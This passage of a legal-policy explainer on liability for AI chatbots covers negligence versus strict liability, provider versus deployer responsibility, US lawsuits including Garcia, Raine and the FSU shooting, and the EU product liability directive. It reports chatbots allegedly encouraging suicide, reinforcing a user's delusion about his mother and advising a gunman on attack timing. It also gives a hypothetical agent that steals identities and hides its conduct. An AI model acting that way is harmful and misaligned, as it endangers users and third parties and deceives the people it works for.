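The drug case is fairly easy, however, because a drug too harmful for anyone to use has no benefit to weigh against the harm, whereas a chatbot that injures a few people may help millions. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims against an entire activity before a jury hears them, but thinks they are less likely to do so for a dangerous AI model than for ordinary driving, which social norms permit. Ramakrishnan and Weil therefore disagree largely about what judges will do.

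Weil also argues that negligence makes causation too hard to prove, because it is hard to trace what extra testing would have changed inside an opaque model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the causation requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For instance, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the user would have heeded a warning.

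### Benefits the provider cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a provider would pay for all the harm it causes other people but couldn't collect the full value of the benefits it gives them. For example, a model might teach programming so well that one pupil learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Few people would want the provider to pay for the theft just because it offered good lessons, but a general rule of strict liability for misuse would require it to.

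Weil answers that the state should subsidise useful AI directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers avoid paying for the harm they cause. In the launch example, a subsidy of 5 would turn the provider's loss of 3 under strict liability into a profit of 2. Weil also thinks fears for innovation are exaggerated. If AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, developers will still have strong reasons to build it, and the threat of damages will slow them only when the risks are nearly as large as the benefits.

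Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for launching a model would not affect what the model does afterwards. Suppose each answer about the safe dose of a common medicine brings the provider $1, gives other people $4 of benefit and causes $3 of expected harm. A provider liable for the harm would lose $2 by answering, so it would train the model to refuse. It would receive the launch subsidy either way. Only a payment tied to this kind of answer would change its decision, and officials would have to set such payments for a huge variety of questions. Under negligence, the provider can answer if it expects a jury to find the answer reasonable.

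How much this matters depends on the subject. Weil argues that when developers can reduce a risk without giving up much that is useful, liability mostly pushes them to reduce it. Anthropic's weapons filters are an example, since they flag very little ordinary traffic. Doing the same for medical questions is much harder, because many of the answers that could injure someone also help people. Strict liability would therefore do less damage to useful services if it covered only help with weapons than if it covered all advice.

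Some advocates propose limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could tell which capabilities qualify. A model's ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably would. But the ability to find flaws in complex code is harder to classify, because attackers and defenders both need it. To decide, a court would have to weigh the risks against the reasons for releasing the model, as courts already do in negligence cases.

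Ramakrishnan would bring negligence close to strict liability in some cases. If a chatbot urges a user to kill himself, or endorses a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting against him, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. The victim's family would not need an expert to identify the faulty test or filter. Under a stronger version of this rule, the provider would have to prove that it had been careful. The inference would not apply to a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, which even a carefully built system will sometimes give. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries, so that a victim could sue if a carelessly built sales agent did something that would be fraud if a human did it.

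### What providers investigate and record

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much people learn about a provider's safety work. To prove negligence, a victim's lawyers look for skipped tests and ignored warnings, and what they find can damage the company's reputation. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that this damage may deter companies more than the money they pay. Under strict liability, lawyers have less reason to look. But Ramakrishnan does not put much weight on this argument for negligence, partly because it seems unfair to make a victim with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. Lawyers would also still look for misconduct under strict liability, because proving it can increase the award.

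A provider that expects such an investigation may prefer not to record risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that negligence liability could discourage companies from studying and documenting them, since the records might later help to prove fault. They listed strict liability and a legal duty to investigate among the possible remedies.

By 2026, Ramakrishnan, one of the three, had come to think that strict liability might make the problem worse. If a provider hosts a model itself and a criminal uses it in an attack, the provider's logs may prove it. If the provider instead publishes the weights and the criminal uses a downloaded copy, the victims may be unable to show which model was involved. Negligence and strict liability therefore both give the provider a reason to choose the release that is harder to trace, but a court could hold that choice against it only under negligence. Ramakrishnan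 therefore wants regulators or independent experts to make sure that companies investigate their risks, whichever liability rule applies.

### When damages would bankrupt the provider

Ramakrishnan's argument about insolvency starts from the fact that a company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose one of three safety programmes:

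| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, which costs $400 million including expected harm. But under strict liability the developer would choose the basic programme, because the developer's programme cost and expected loss would total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

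Suppose instead that courts apply negligence and treat the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer then pays $50 million for the advanced programme and has no liability. That is less than the $60 million it would face with the basic programme, so it switches, which halves the risk.

On the same figures, if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer can spend $200 million to avoid liability or keep the basic programme at a total cost of $60 million. It keeps the basic programme. Ramakrishnan is right that a negligence rule gives a nearly bankrupt company an extra reason to be careful, but that reason may be too weak when the necessary care is expensive. To address this, Weil would keep strict liability but change the damages and require insurance.

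### Scrutiny of the people who build the model

Choi defends negligence because it requires a court to examine the conduct of the engineers who designed, tested and maintained the system. Product liability and strict liability direct attention to the system itself, which lets those engineers distance themselves from the harm. This argument has little to do with the totals in these tables.

Software developers have disagreed for decades about what careful work looks like, and there is little evidence that any one method is clearly safer. Choi therefore suggests that AI developers might be judged by a standard of customary care, as doctors and lawyers are. A developer would be liable only for departing from established practices, which could include those of a minority school of thought. Experts would have to explain these customs in court, which would make them more public. Courts could still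 condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

Customary care might set the standard too low. If most providers in the first example had only basic guardrails, a court would accept them, and 5 of preventable harm would continue. A customary standard could still improve the worst providers. A court might soon treat at least some of the defences in FAR.AI's minimum standard as customary, since competing developers already use them.

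Fathom, an organisation at which the policy writer Dean Ball is a fellow, objects to leaving such questions to a jury. Jurors, who are not experts, may have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. Their answer also comes only after people have been hurt. The objection is strongest against negligence, because a jury applying strict liability would not have to judge the tests.

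### The main instrument or a supplement?

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a supporting role mainly because of the harms it misses. They list untraceable harms, catastrophic harms, and election interference, which may injure a whole society without giving any one person a claim. They also worry about overconfident companies. If several developers misjudge their own risks, the one that most underestimates them will be the keenest to launch and the least deterred by the threat of damages.

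They also see advantages in tort law. A court can judge a new kind of failure without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. A company that follows the regulations can still be negligent if the rest of its industry is more careful, so liability can lead to more safety than the regulations require.

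Weil accepts part of the criticism but thinks regulation has many of the same weaknesses. A regulator also has to estimate the risk, and has to do it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from the failure. Courts may develop the law too slowly, but a legislature could announce strict liability in advance, and companies would respond long before the first judgment because they would expect to pay. For overconfident developers, Weil would rely on mandatory insurance, which brings in an insurer with its own money at risk.

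Weil concedes that liability would leave some problems unsolved. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and a competitor then rushes out something dangerous, no court would hold the first company liable. Safety research also benefits every developer, so each will probably do too little of it even if it pays for its own harms. Weil favors research subsidies and perhaps direct regulation of open models. Both sides therefore want more than one policy. They differ most over traceable injuries, where Weil would rely on strict liability and van der Merwe and colleagues would also want safety standards.

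### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would move most of these disputes out of tort law. Ball believes software has driven American growth partly because its makers have rarely had to fear lawsuits, and that unrestricted tort liability could end this. Tort liability also compensates people erratically, since a lucky few win large sums.

Ball would prefer providers and their business customers to divide the risk by contract. AI systems acting for each side could negotiate the terms quickly. A provider might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover for routine work but accept much less of the risk for a hospital. The law could set minimum terms and require providers to publish basic information about their models. In return, the law would shield providers from tort claims. Ball presents this in Hyperdimensional as a sketch and does not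 expect it to deal with catastrophes.

A reader replying beneath the essay identifies the main gap, which is that the hardest cases involve a careless developer and an injured stranger who have no contract with each other. Ball suggests that a contract could include compensation for outsiders, but the outsiders would have no part in the negotiation. What they would accept also depends on what they could win in court without a contract, so the law still has to decide what they are owed. If it gives them nothing, the loss falls on the people who could do least to prevent it, such as the swindled pensioners, who can't improve the chatbot's fraud filter.

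The law once relied much more heavily on contract. According to an article in Lawfare, someone injured by a product in the nineteenth century could generally sue the seller in tort only if they had a contract with the seller. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case, removed that requirement. Contracts can also leave customers unprotected. Tschider argues that terms limiting liability distance AI companies from the harm they cause and make victims less likely to recover anything. Ball acknowledges that ordinary users have almost no power to negotiate such terms. The proposal is therefore more convincing for an airline or a hospital than for a teenager using a chatbot.

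### The electric-motor objection

The AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to making developers liable for misuse. In a passage quoted by The Argument, Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that the manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so the law should regulate the finished device rather than the motor.

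The Argument replies that consumer chatbots are finished products. Their makers take thousands of decisions about how they behave, and nearly everyone uses them through the maker's own website or app. In economic terms, liability is useful only if the company can reduce the harm. A provider can see a request for help with a bomb and refuse it, whereas a motor manufacturer can't make a motor that works in blenders but not in bombs. Weil draws a similar contrast with guns, which can't be made suitable for defending a home but not for murder.

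Ng's comparison works better for downloadable models, because the provider does not see the requests. But the provider still chose to publish the weights and could have tested the model first. Ramakrishnan agrees with Ng that a developer should not be liable merely because a criminal found its model useful. If a model makes it quicker to send email, for example, someone will use it to send malware. But Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity for misuse indefensible and would let courts ask whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent the misuse.

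### Should the provider or the deployer pay?

When a deployer's product causes the harm, the law also has to divide the loss between the deployer and the provider. Ramakrishnan describes a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis, the university should probably pay, and the provider should not unless it had reason to expect the carelessness.

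Weil gives an example that supports the opposite conclusion. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides what it is doing, so reasonable care by the user would not have prevented the theft. Weil helped draft a Rhode Island bill for such cases. The developer would pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort in a human, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Pearson (2026) also wants to protect end users, through a "negligence shield", because AI models are so complex and unpredictable.

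In these examples, one party is clearly in a better position to prevent the harm. More often, the provider can make the model more accurate and the deployer can check its output, and a rule that encourages one may discourage the other. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a working paper from the University of Barcelona, built a mathematical model of this problem. In one application, an engineering firm asks an AI system whether a design is safe to build:

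1. The provider decides how much to invest in accuracy and sets a price. The firm knows the general state of the technology but can't see this provider's investment.
2. The firm decides whether to buy the system. If it does, it receives a recommendation.
3. The firm can pay to check the recommendation, though the check may miss an error.
4. The firm builds or abandons the design. If it builds an unsafe one, outsiders suffer harm and the firm's reputation suffers too.

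With probability p, the system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise, it hallucinates a recommendation that is correct half the time, by luck. Overall, its recommendation is correct with probability (1 + p)/2.

The paper illustrates the firm's decision with an example. Building is worth 4 to the firm, 30% of designs are unsafe, and an unsafe design causes 20 in harm to outsiders and 4 in damage to the firm's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. If p is 0.5, one in eight of the designs the system approves is unsafe.

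If the firm is liable, building an approved design without a check brings it 4 − 24/8 = 1 on average. Checking first raises this to about 1.9, so the firm checks. If the provider is liable, the firm risks only its reputation, and building without a check brings it 4 − 4/8 = 3.5 on average. The firm then doesn't check, because paying for the check and abandoning some designs would reduce this to about 2.4.

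The provider's incentives are the reverse. If the firm is liable, the provider gains nothing by improving accuracy, because it pays no damages and the firm, which can't see the improvement, won't pay more for it. If the provider is liable, it invests enough to raise p from 0.5 to about 0.63.

With these figures, under De Chiara and colleagues' formulas, it is better to make the firm liable when the technology's starting reliability is between about 14% and 65%, because the firm's checks are then worth more than the provider's extra investment. Above 65%, it is better to make the provider liable, and above 89% the firm would not bother to check even if it were liable. The percentages depend on the invented figures, but the paper proves more generally that making the deployer liable can be the better rule only if it leads the deployer to check, and that making the provider liable is always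 better once the technology is accurate enough. As models become more reliable, liability should therefore move towards the provider.

A firm that worries about its reputation may refuse to use a moderately reliable system if the provider is liable. The firm knows that it would have too little reason to pay for checks, and that an unchecked mistake would still hurt its reputation. If the firm were liable instead, it might use the same system with checks.

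De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the provider pays only if the deployer checked the output. This encourages checking, sometimes too much, because the deployer may check just to pass on the liability. If the system is so accurate that nobody checks, the provider never pays and has no reason to improve it. The deployer would also need to prove in court that it had checked. Splitting the damages gives each side part of the incentive, but increasing one side's share reduces the other's.

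The conflict arises because the deployer can't see how much the provider has invested. De Chiara and colleagues show that if it could, making the deployer liable would produce both the right checks and the right investment, since deployers would pay more for an accurate system. In Tsoy's model, deployers can see the provider's safety work before they bargain, so moving existing liability from them to the provider changes only the fee. Independent tests that let buyers compare models would bring the real market closer to Tsoy's model and make it less important which company the law holds liable.

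A provider can also accept liability voluntarily to show that it has a reason to invest in safety. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers if someone sues them for copyright infringement over material its AI produced, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this promise may commit Microsoft to preventing infringement. But their model has only one provider and assumes that both the provider and the deployer can pay for any harm. If a small deployer can't pay, making it liable wouldn't fully compensate the victims or give it enough reason to check.

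## When can a provider be held liable today, and does a missing guardrail count?

In the United States, an injured person can already sue a provider under ordinary state tort law, and at least one federal judge has accepted that a missing age check can count as a defect in a chatbot. But that ruling came early in a case that later settled. By early December 2026, no verdict had been reported in any American lawsuit over a chatbot's part in a death, and judges had mostly decided whether these cases could continue.

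How much a ruling establishes depends on the stage of the case. A provider usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the claim. The judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether the law would allow a remedy. If the claim survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses in discovery. The provider can then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. A plaintiff who defeats a motion to dismiss has therefore proved nothing about the chatbot, but has gained access to the provider's records and given the provider a reason to settle.

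### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app and fell in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

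The companies argued that the app was a service, so product liability could not apply. Florida's courts follow an old summary of product law that gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judges elsewhere have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. One rejected a product claim from a mother who blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. However, a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case where the app allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone. The alleged fault was in the app itself rather than in any idea it expressed.

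Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. She objected to content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent material, had no reporting mechanism and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

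On this reasoning a missing guardrail can count. An age check is plainly part of the app, but an output filter is harder to classify because its purpose is to change which words reach the user. A provider can argue that a claim over a missing filter is a complaint about expression, and the plaintiff can reply that the filter is a safety component the app lacked. Conway's reasoning favours the plaintiff, since she wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other judges agree, lawyers could restate most complaints about a chatbot's words as complaints about its design, and the exception for ideas would exclude few claims.

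Classifying a language model as a product can help plaintiffs. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff.

A plaintiff who loses on the product question may still have a negligence claim. A California court dismissed the product liability claims against social media companies in October 2023 but let a negligence claim against all of them continue, as it recounted in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). Negligence requires a duty of care, and Conway found one in Garcia's case because the companies had allegedly released an app that created a foreseeable risk, which they were in a position to control. She did not accept that they had taken on a special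 responsibility for Sewell, as a hospital does for a patient in its custody.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also considered when the supplier of a model shares responsibility for someone else's app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied specialised computing that the app needed to run. Judge Conway thought this was enough for the claim to proceed. She added that Google would not have been a component supplier if the app's maker had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. A provider that works closely with a deployer is therefore more exposed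 to liability under this rule than one whose published research the deployer copied.

No higher court reviewed any of this. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that Conway refused the companies permission to appeal early, and according to Mondaq the case settled before she reached the merits of the design and warning claims. The law professor Eric Goldman suggested on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

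### Does the law protect what a chatbot writes?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awards. The companies in Garcia's case argued that their users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that a company could raise its users' rights, as a beer seller had once done for young men it could not serve. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

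In a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide which those are. Conway relied partly on that question. Likewise, nobody at Character.AI chose the sentences that Sewell read. The companies compared the chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway found that they had not explained why the comparison held.

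FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. The critics have a good point about precedent, since judges have repeatedly rejected lawsuits that blamed games and films for violence. There is also some tension in the ruling, because if the right belongs to the listener, it is not obvious why the lack of a human speaker should matter so much. An appeal court could well decide that chatbot output is speech, which would threaten claims about what a chatbot wrote more than claims about a missing age check or reporting button.

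Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, offers a different defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum. The protection does not cover material that the service helped create, and a chatbot composes its own replies. A provider would have a better argument if its chatbot had only reproduced a passage from someone's website. Conway did not rule on Section 230.

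Social media companies have a stronger claim to this protection because their users write the posts, but even they have had trouble relying on it. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge again rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three cases about harm to young users to trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026), state-court verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors. These cases are the closest precedents for chatbot plaintiffs. They show that claims about harmful design can win at trial, although they don't bind a court hearing a chatbot case.

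### How the Raine family turns a missing guardrail into a defect

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and cut him off from the people close to him.

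In their complaint, they argue that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to automatically refuse requests for copyrighted text but not to automatically end conversations about self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that nothing stopped the conversations. The copyright guardrail is useful evidence that a safer design was available, because OpenAI could hardly call automatic refusal impossible or too expensive while using it to protect publishers.

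The comparison is weaker on causation. Refusing to reproduce a song prevents that request from harming the songwriter, but ending a conversation with a suicidal boy leaves him in danger and may take away something he was confiding in. The Raines need evidence that stopping the conversation, or alerting an adult, would probably have saved their son.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the complaint, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

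The figure of 100 referrals could help either side. A jury might conclude that OpenAI had a working guardrail that Adam ignored, or that the software had detected the danger more than 100 times and a careful company would have done something else well before the hundredth. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could also help either side. They suggest that he might have died anyway, but they made the risk easier to foresee once he had described them to the chatbot. The full chat history will matter more than either side's totals because it shows what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals.

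### When the user harms someone else

Causation becomes more complicated when a user attacks another person. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Both estates have sued OpenAI, in separate courts, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. Fortune (2025) called her estate's case the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Her estate also sued Microsoft, alleging that it approved the model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

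OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve all the issues in the federal one. He did not rule on the substance of the claims, though the Courthouse News headline, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, could suggest that OpenAI lost on it.

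Seeborg's reasons still bear on guardrails. He pointed out that a model might encourage a user to harm himself but not others, and that a provider might know about only one of these risks. A missing suicide safeguard might therefore support the son's claim but not the mother's. Her estate might have to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that its chatbot could strengthen a user's delusions about a particular person.

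### Does a provider have to warn anyone?

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Family of Florida Mass Shooting Victim Suing OpenAI* (2026), she alleges that the accused gunman, student Phoenix Ikner, had talked to ChatGPT about mass shootings, the lethality of his weapons and the busiest times at the student union. The system did not flag or escalate these conversations. Joshi is seeking compensatory and punitive damages.

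She objects to the lack of two guardrails. An output filter could have prevented ChatGPT from answering the questions. OpenAI also failed to tell anyone, and doing so would have required account monitoring and a procedure for contacting the police. Her lawyers argue that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm, PBS reported.

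OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) takes OpenAI's side on the facts, saying that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to murder. Prosecutors claim that in the same conversations ChatGPT advised Ikner on where and when an attack would have the most victims, according to Fortune (2026).

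American law does not usually require anyone to stop a stranger from committing a crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told his psychotherapist that he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. The state's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The case involved a professional relationship with one patient and a threat against an identifiable person. Joshi is asking for a broader duty, to recognise a plan scattered across months of conversations and aimed at nobody in particular.

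Such a duty could lead to many false reports. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a plaintiffs' memorandum filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each week would flag 70,000 innocent people. Staff could review the flags before calling the police, but the police would still visit some novelists, hunters and worried students. A court could avoid this by imposing a duty only when the provider's staff already know of a specific threat.

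A stalking case in San Francisco comes closer to that situation. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in April, a woman accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, the claim traditionally used against someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be dangerous. She feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. As Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the court kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. The court issued only a temporary order and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. The case still shows that a court can order a guardrail, here an access limit, within days and before anyone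 has proved a claim.

### Where the American cases stand

Most of the private lawsuits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 cases from several California counties as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number 5431. They include the Raine case and the one brought for Suzanne Adams's estate, although the plaintiffs' lawyers in both opposed coordination. Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in their own case.

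The plaintiffs who requested coordination described eight cases, all alleging that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing and guardrails. They object to its tendency to agree with users, its humanlike manner, its memory of intimate details and its failures to respond to distress. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), five of the eight involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only two involve minors, so even a perfect age check would not have addressed most of the cases.

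The cases have moved slowly. The February order paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge, and it barred challenges to the complaints in the meantime. In August, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Plaintiffs keep filing new claims, which involve other kinds of guardrail. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in October over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

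State governments are using a different theory. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of deception, saying it promised parents and other users a safe product when the product was harmful. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. Iowa also makes a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

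Guardrails play a different role in a deception case than in an injury case. The states point out that some of OpenAI's safeguards are easy to get around, which matters because the company had advertised safety. Under a state consumer-protection law, an attorney general can often seek penalties and a court order without proving that the deception caused a particular death. Proving causation is the hardest part of the Raines' case. But a company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

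| Case | Latest reported step | What it decided about liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia | Settlement, after the judge let most claims proceed in May 2025 | Nothing on whether the app was defective or caused the death |
| Coordinated California cases, including Raine | Approval of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, August 2026 | Nothing |
| Federal murder-suicide case | Refusal to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, April 2026 | Nothing |
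| Florida State University shooting | OpenAI's request for dismissal | No reported ruling |
| San Francisco stalking case | Temporary order keeping an account blocked, April 2026 | Nothing |
| Nine state suits | Filing by Florida in June and eight other states in October 2026 | No reported ruling |

No trial date had been reported for the coordinated cases by early December. In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that chatbot litigation has "a paucity of appellate authority". For now, providers have to estimate their liability from a few early rulings, most of which don't bind other courts.

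Congress could settle the product question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken express promises about the product. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive this liability. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the product caused the harm, so the dispute over Adam Raine's chat history would be much the same. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

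### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. If a chatbot changes every few months, people will probably dispute when a new version counts as a new product.

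A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Courts consider the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. A chatbot intended for teenagers should therefore be safe even for those who use it in foreseeable but unwise ways. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a competitor's stronger filter would not by itself make a chatbot defective.

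If the parents of the fifteen-year-old in the earlier example lived in the EU and their son had used a chatbot released in 2027, they would have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between the two. If they presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court could order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as chat logs and safety tests. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the court could protect trade secrets. The court could also order the parents to disclose evidence.

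The court would presume that the chatbot was defective in any of these situations:

- The provider fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it.
- The chatbot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction causes the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity or a similar obstacle makes proof excessively difficult, and the parents show that a defect is likely.

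The provider could try to rebut the presumption. A court similarly presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, and it can also do so when proof is excessively difficult but a causal link is likely. This partly addresses Weil's concern about proving causation. The rule on mandatory safety requirements also strengthens safety mandates. If a law required chatbots to have a self-harm filter and the provider had none, the parents would not need an expert to prove that a reasonable design includes one.

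The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim. The man whose chatbot encouraged his belief in a hidden law of physics might have a claim if he developed a recognised illness, but the swindled pensioners would not, because they lost only money. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

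A provider has a defence if it can show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. It usually can't escape liability by blaming the defect on a later update, or on the lack of a necessary safety update, if the software was still under its control. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the provider owes the victim, so a criminal's involvement would not by itself excuse a provider whose guardrail was defective. Providers also can't exclude this liability by contract.

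EU law draws a line similar to the one Conway drew between an app and its ideas. The directive's introductory text states that information is not a product. In a case decided under the older law, an Austrian newspaper column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider will presumably argue that a chatbot's mistaken medical advice is also just information. The injured person can answer that the software produced the advice and that a better filter would have stopped it. How courts resolve this will determine whether the directive covers bad advice at all.

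In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume causation in some cases. It could have helped people whose losses the product directive excludes, such as victims of discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those victims must now rely on each country's own rules about fault.

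## Have lawsuits changed the guardrails on chatbots?

Character.AI and OpenAI both added guardrails after bereaved parents sued them, and Character.AI eventually barred minors from open-ended chats with its characters. Neither company had lost a case when it made these changes. Reporters, regulators and legislators were pressing both companies in the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much effect liability had.

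### Character.AI from the first suit to the settlement

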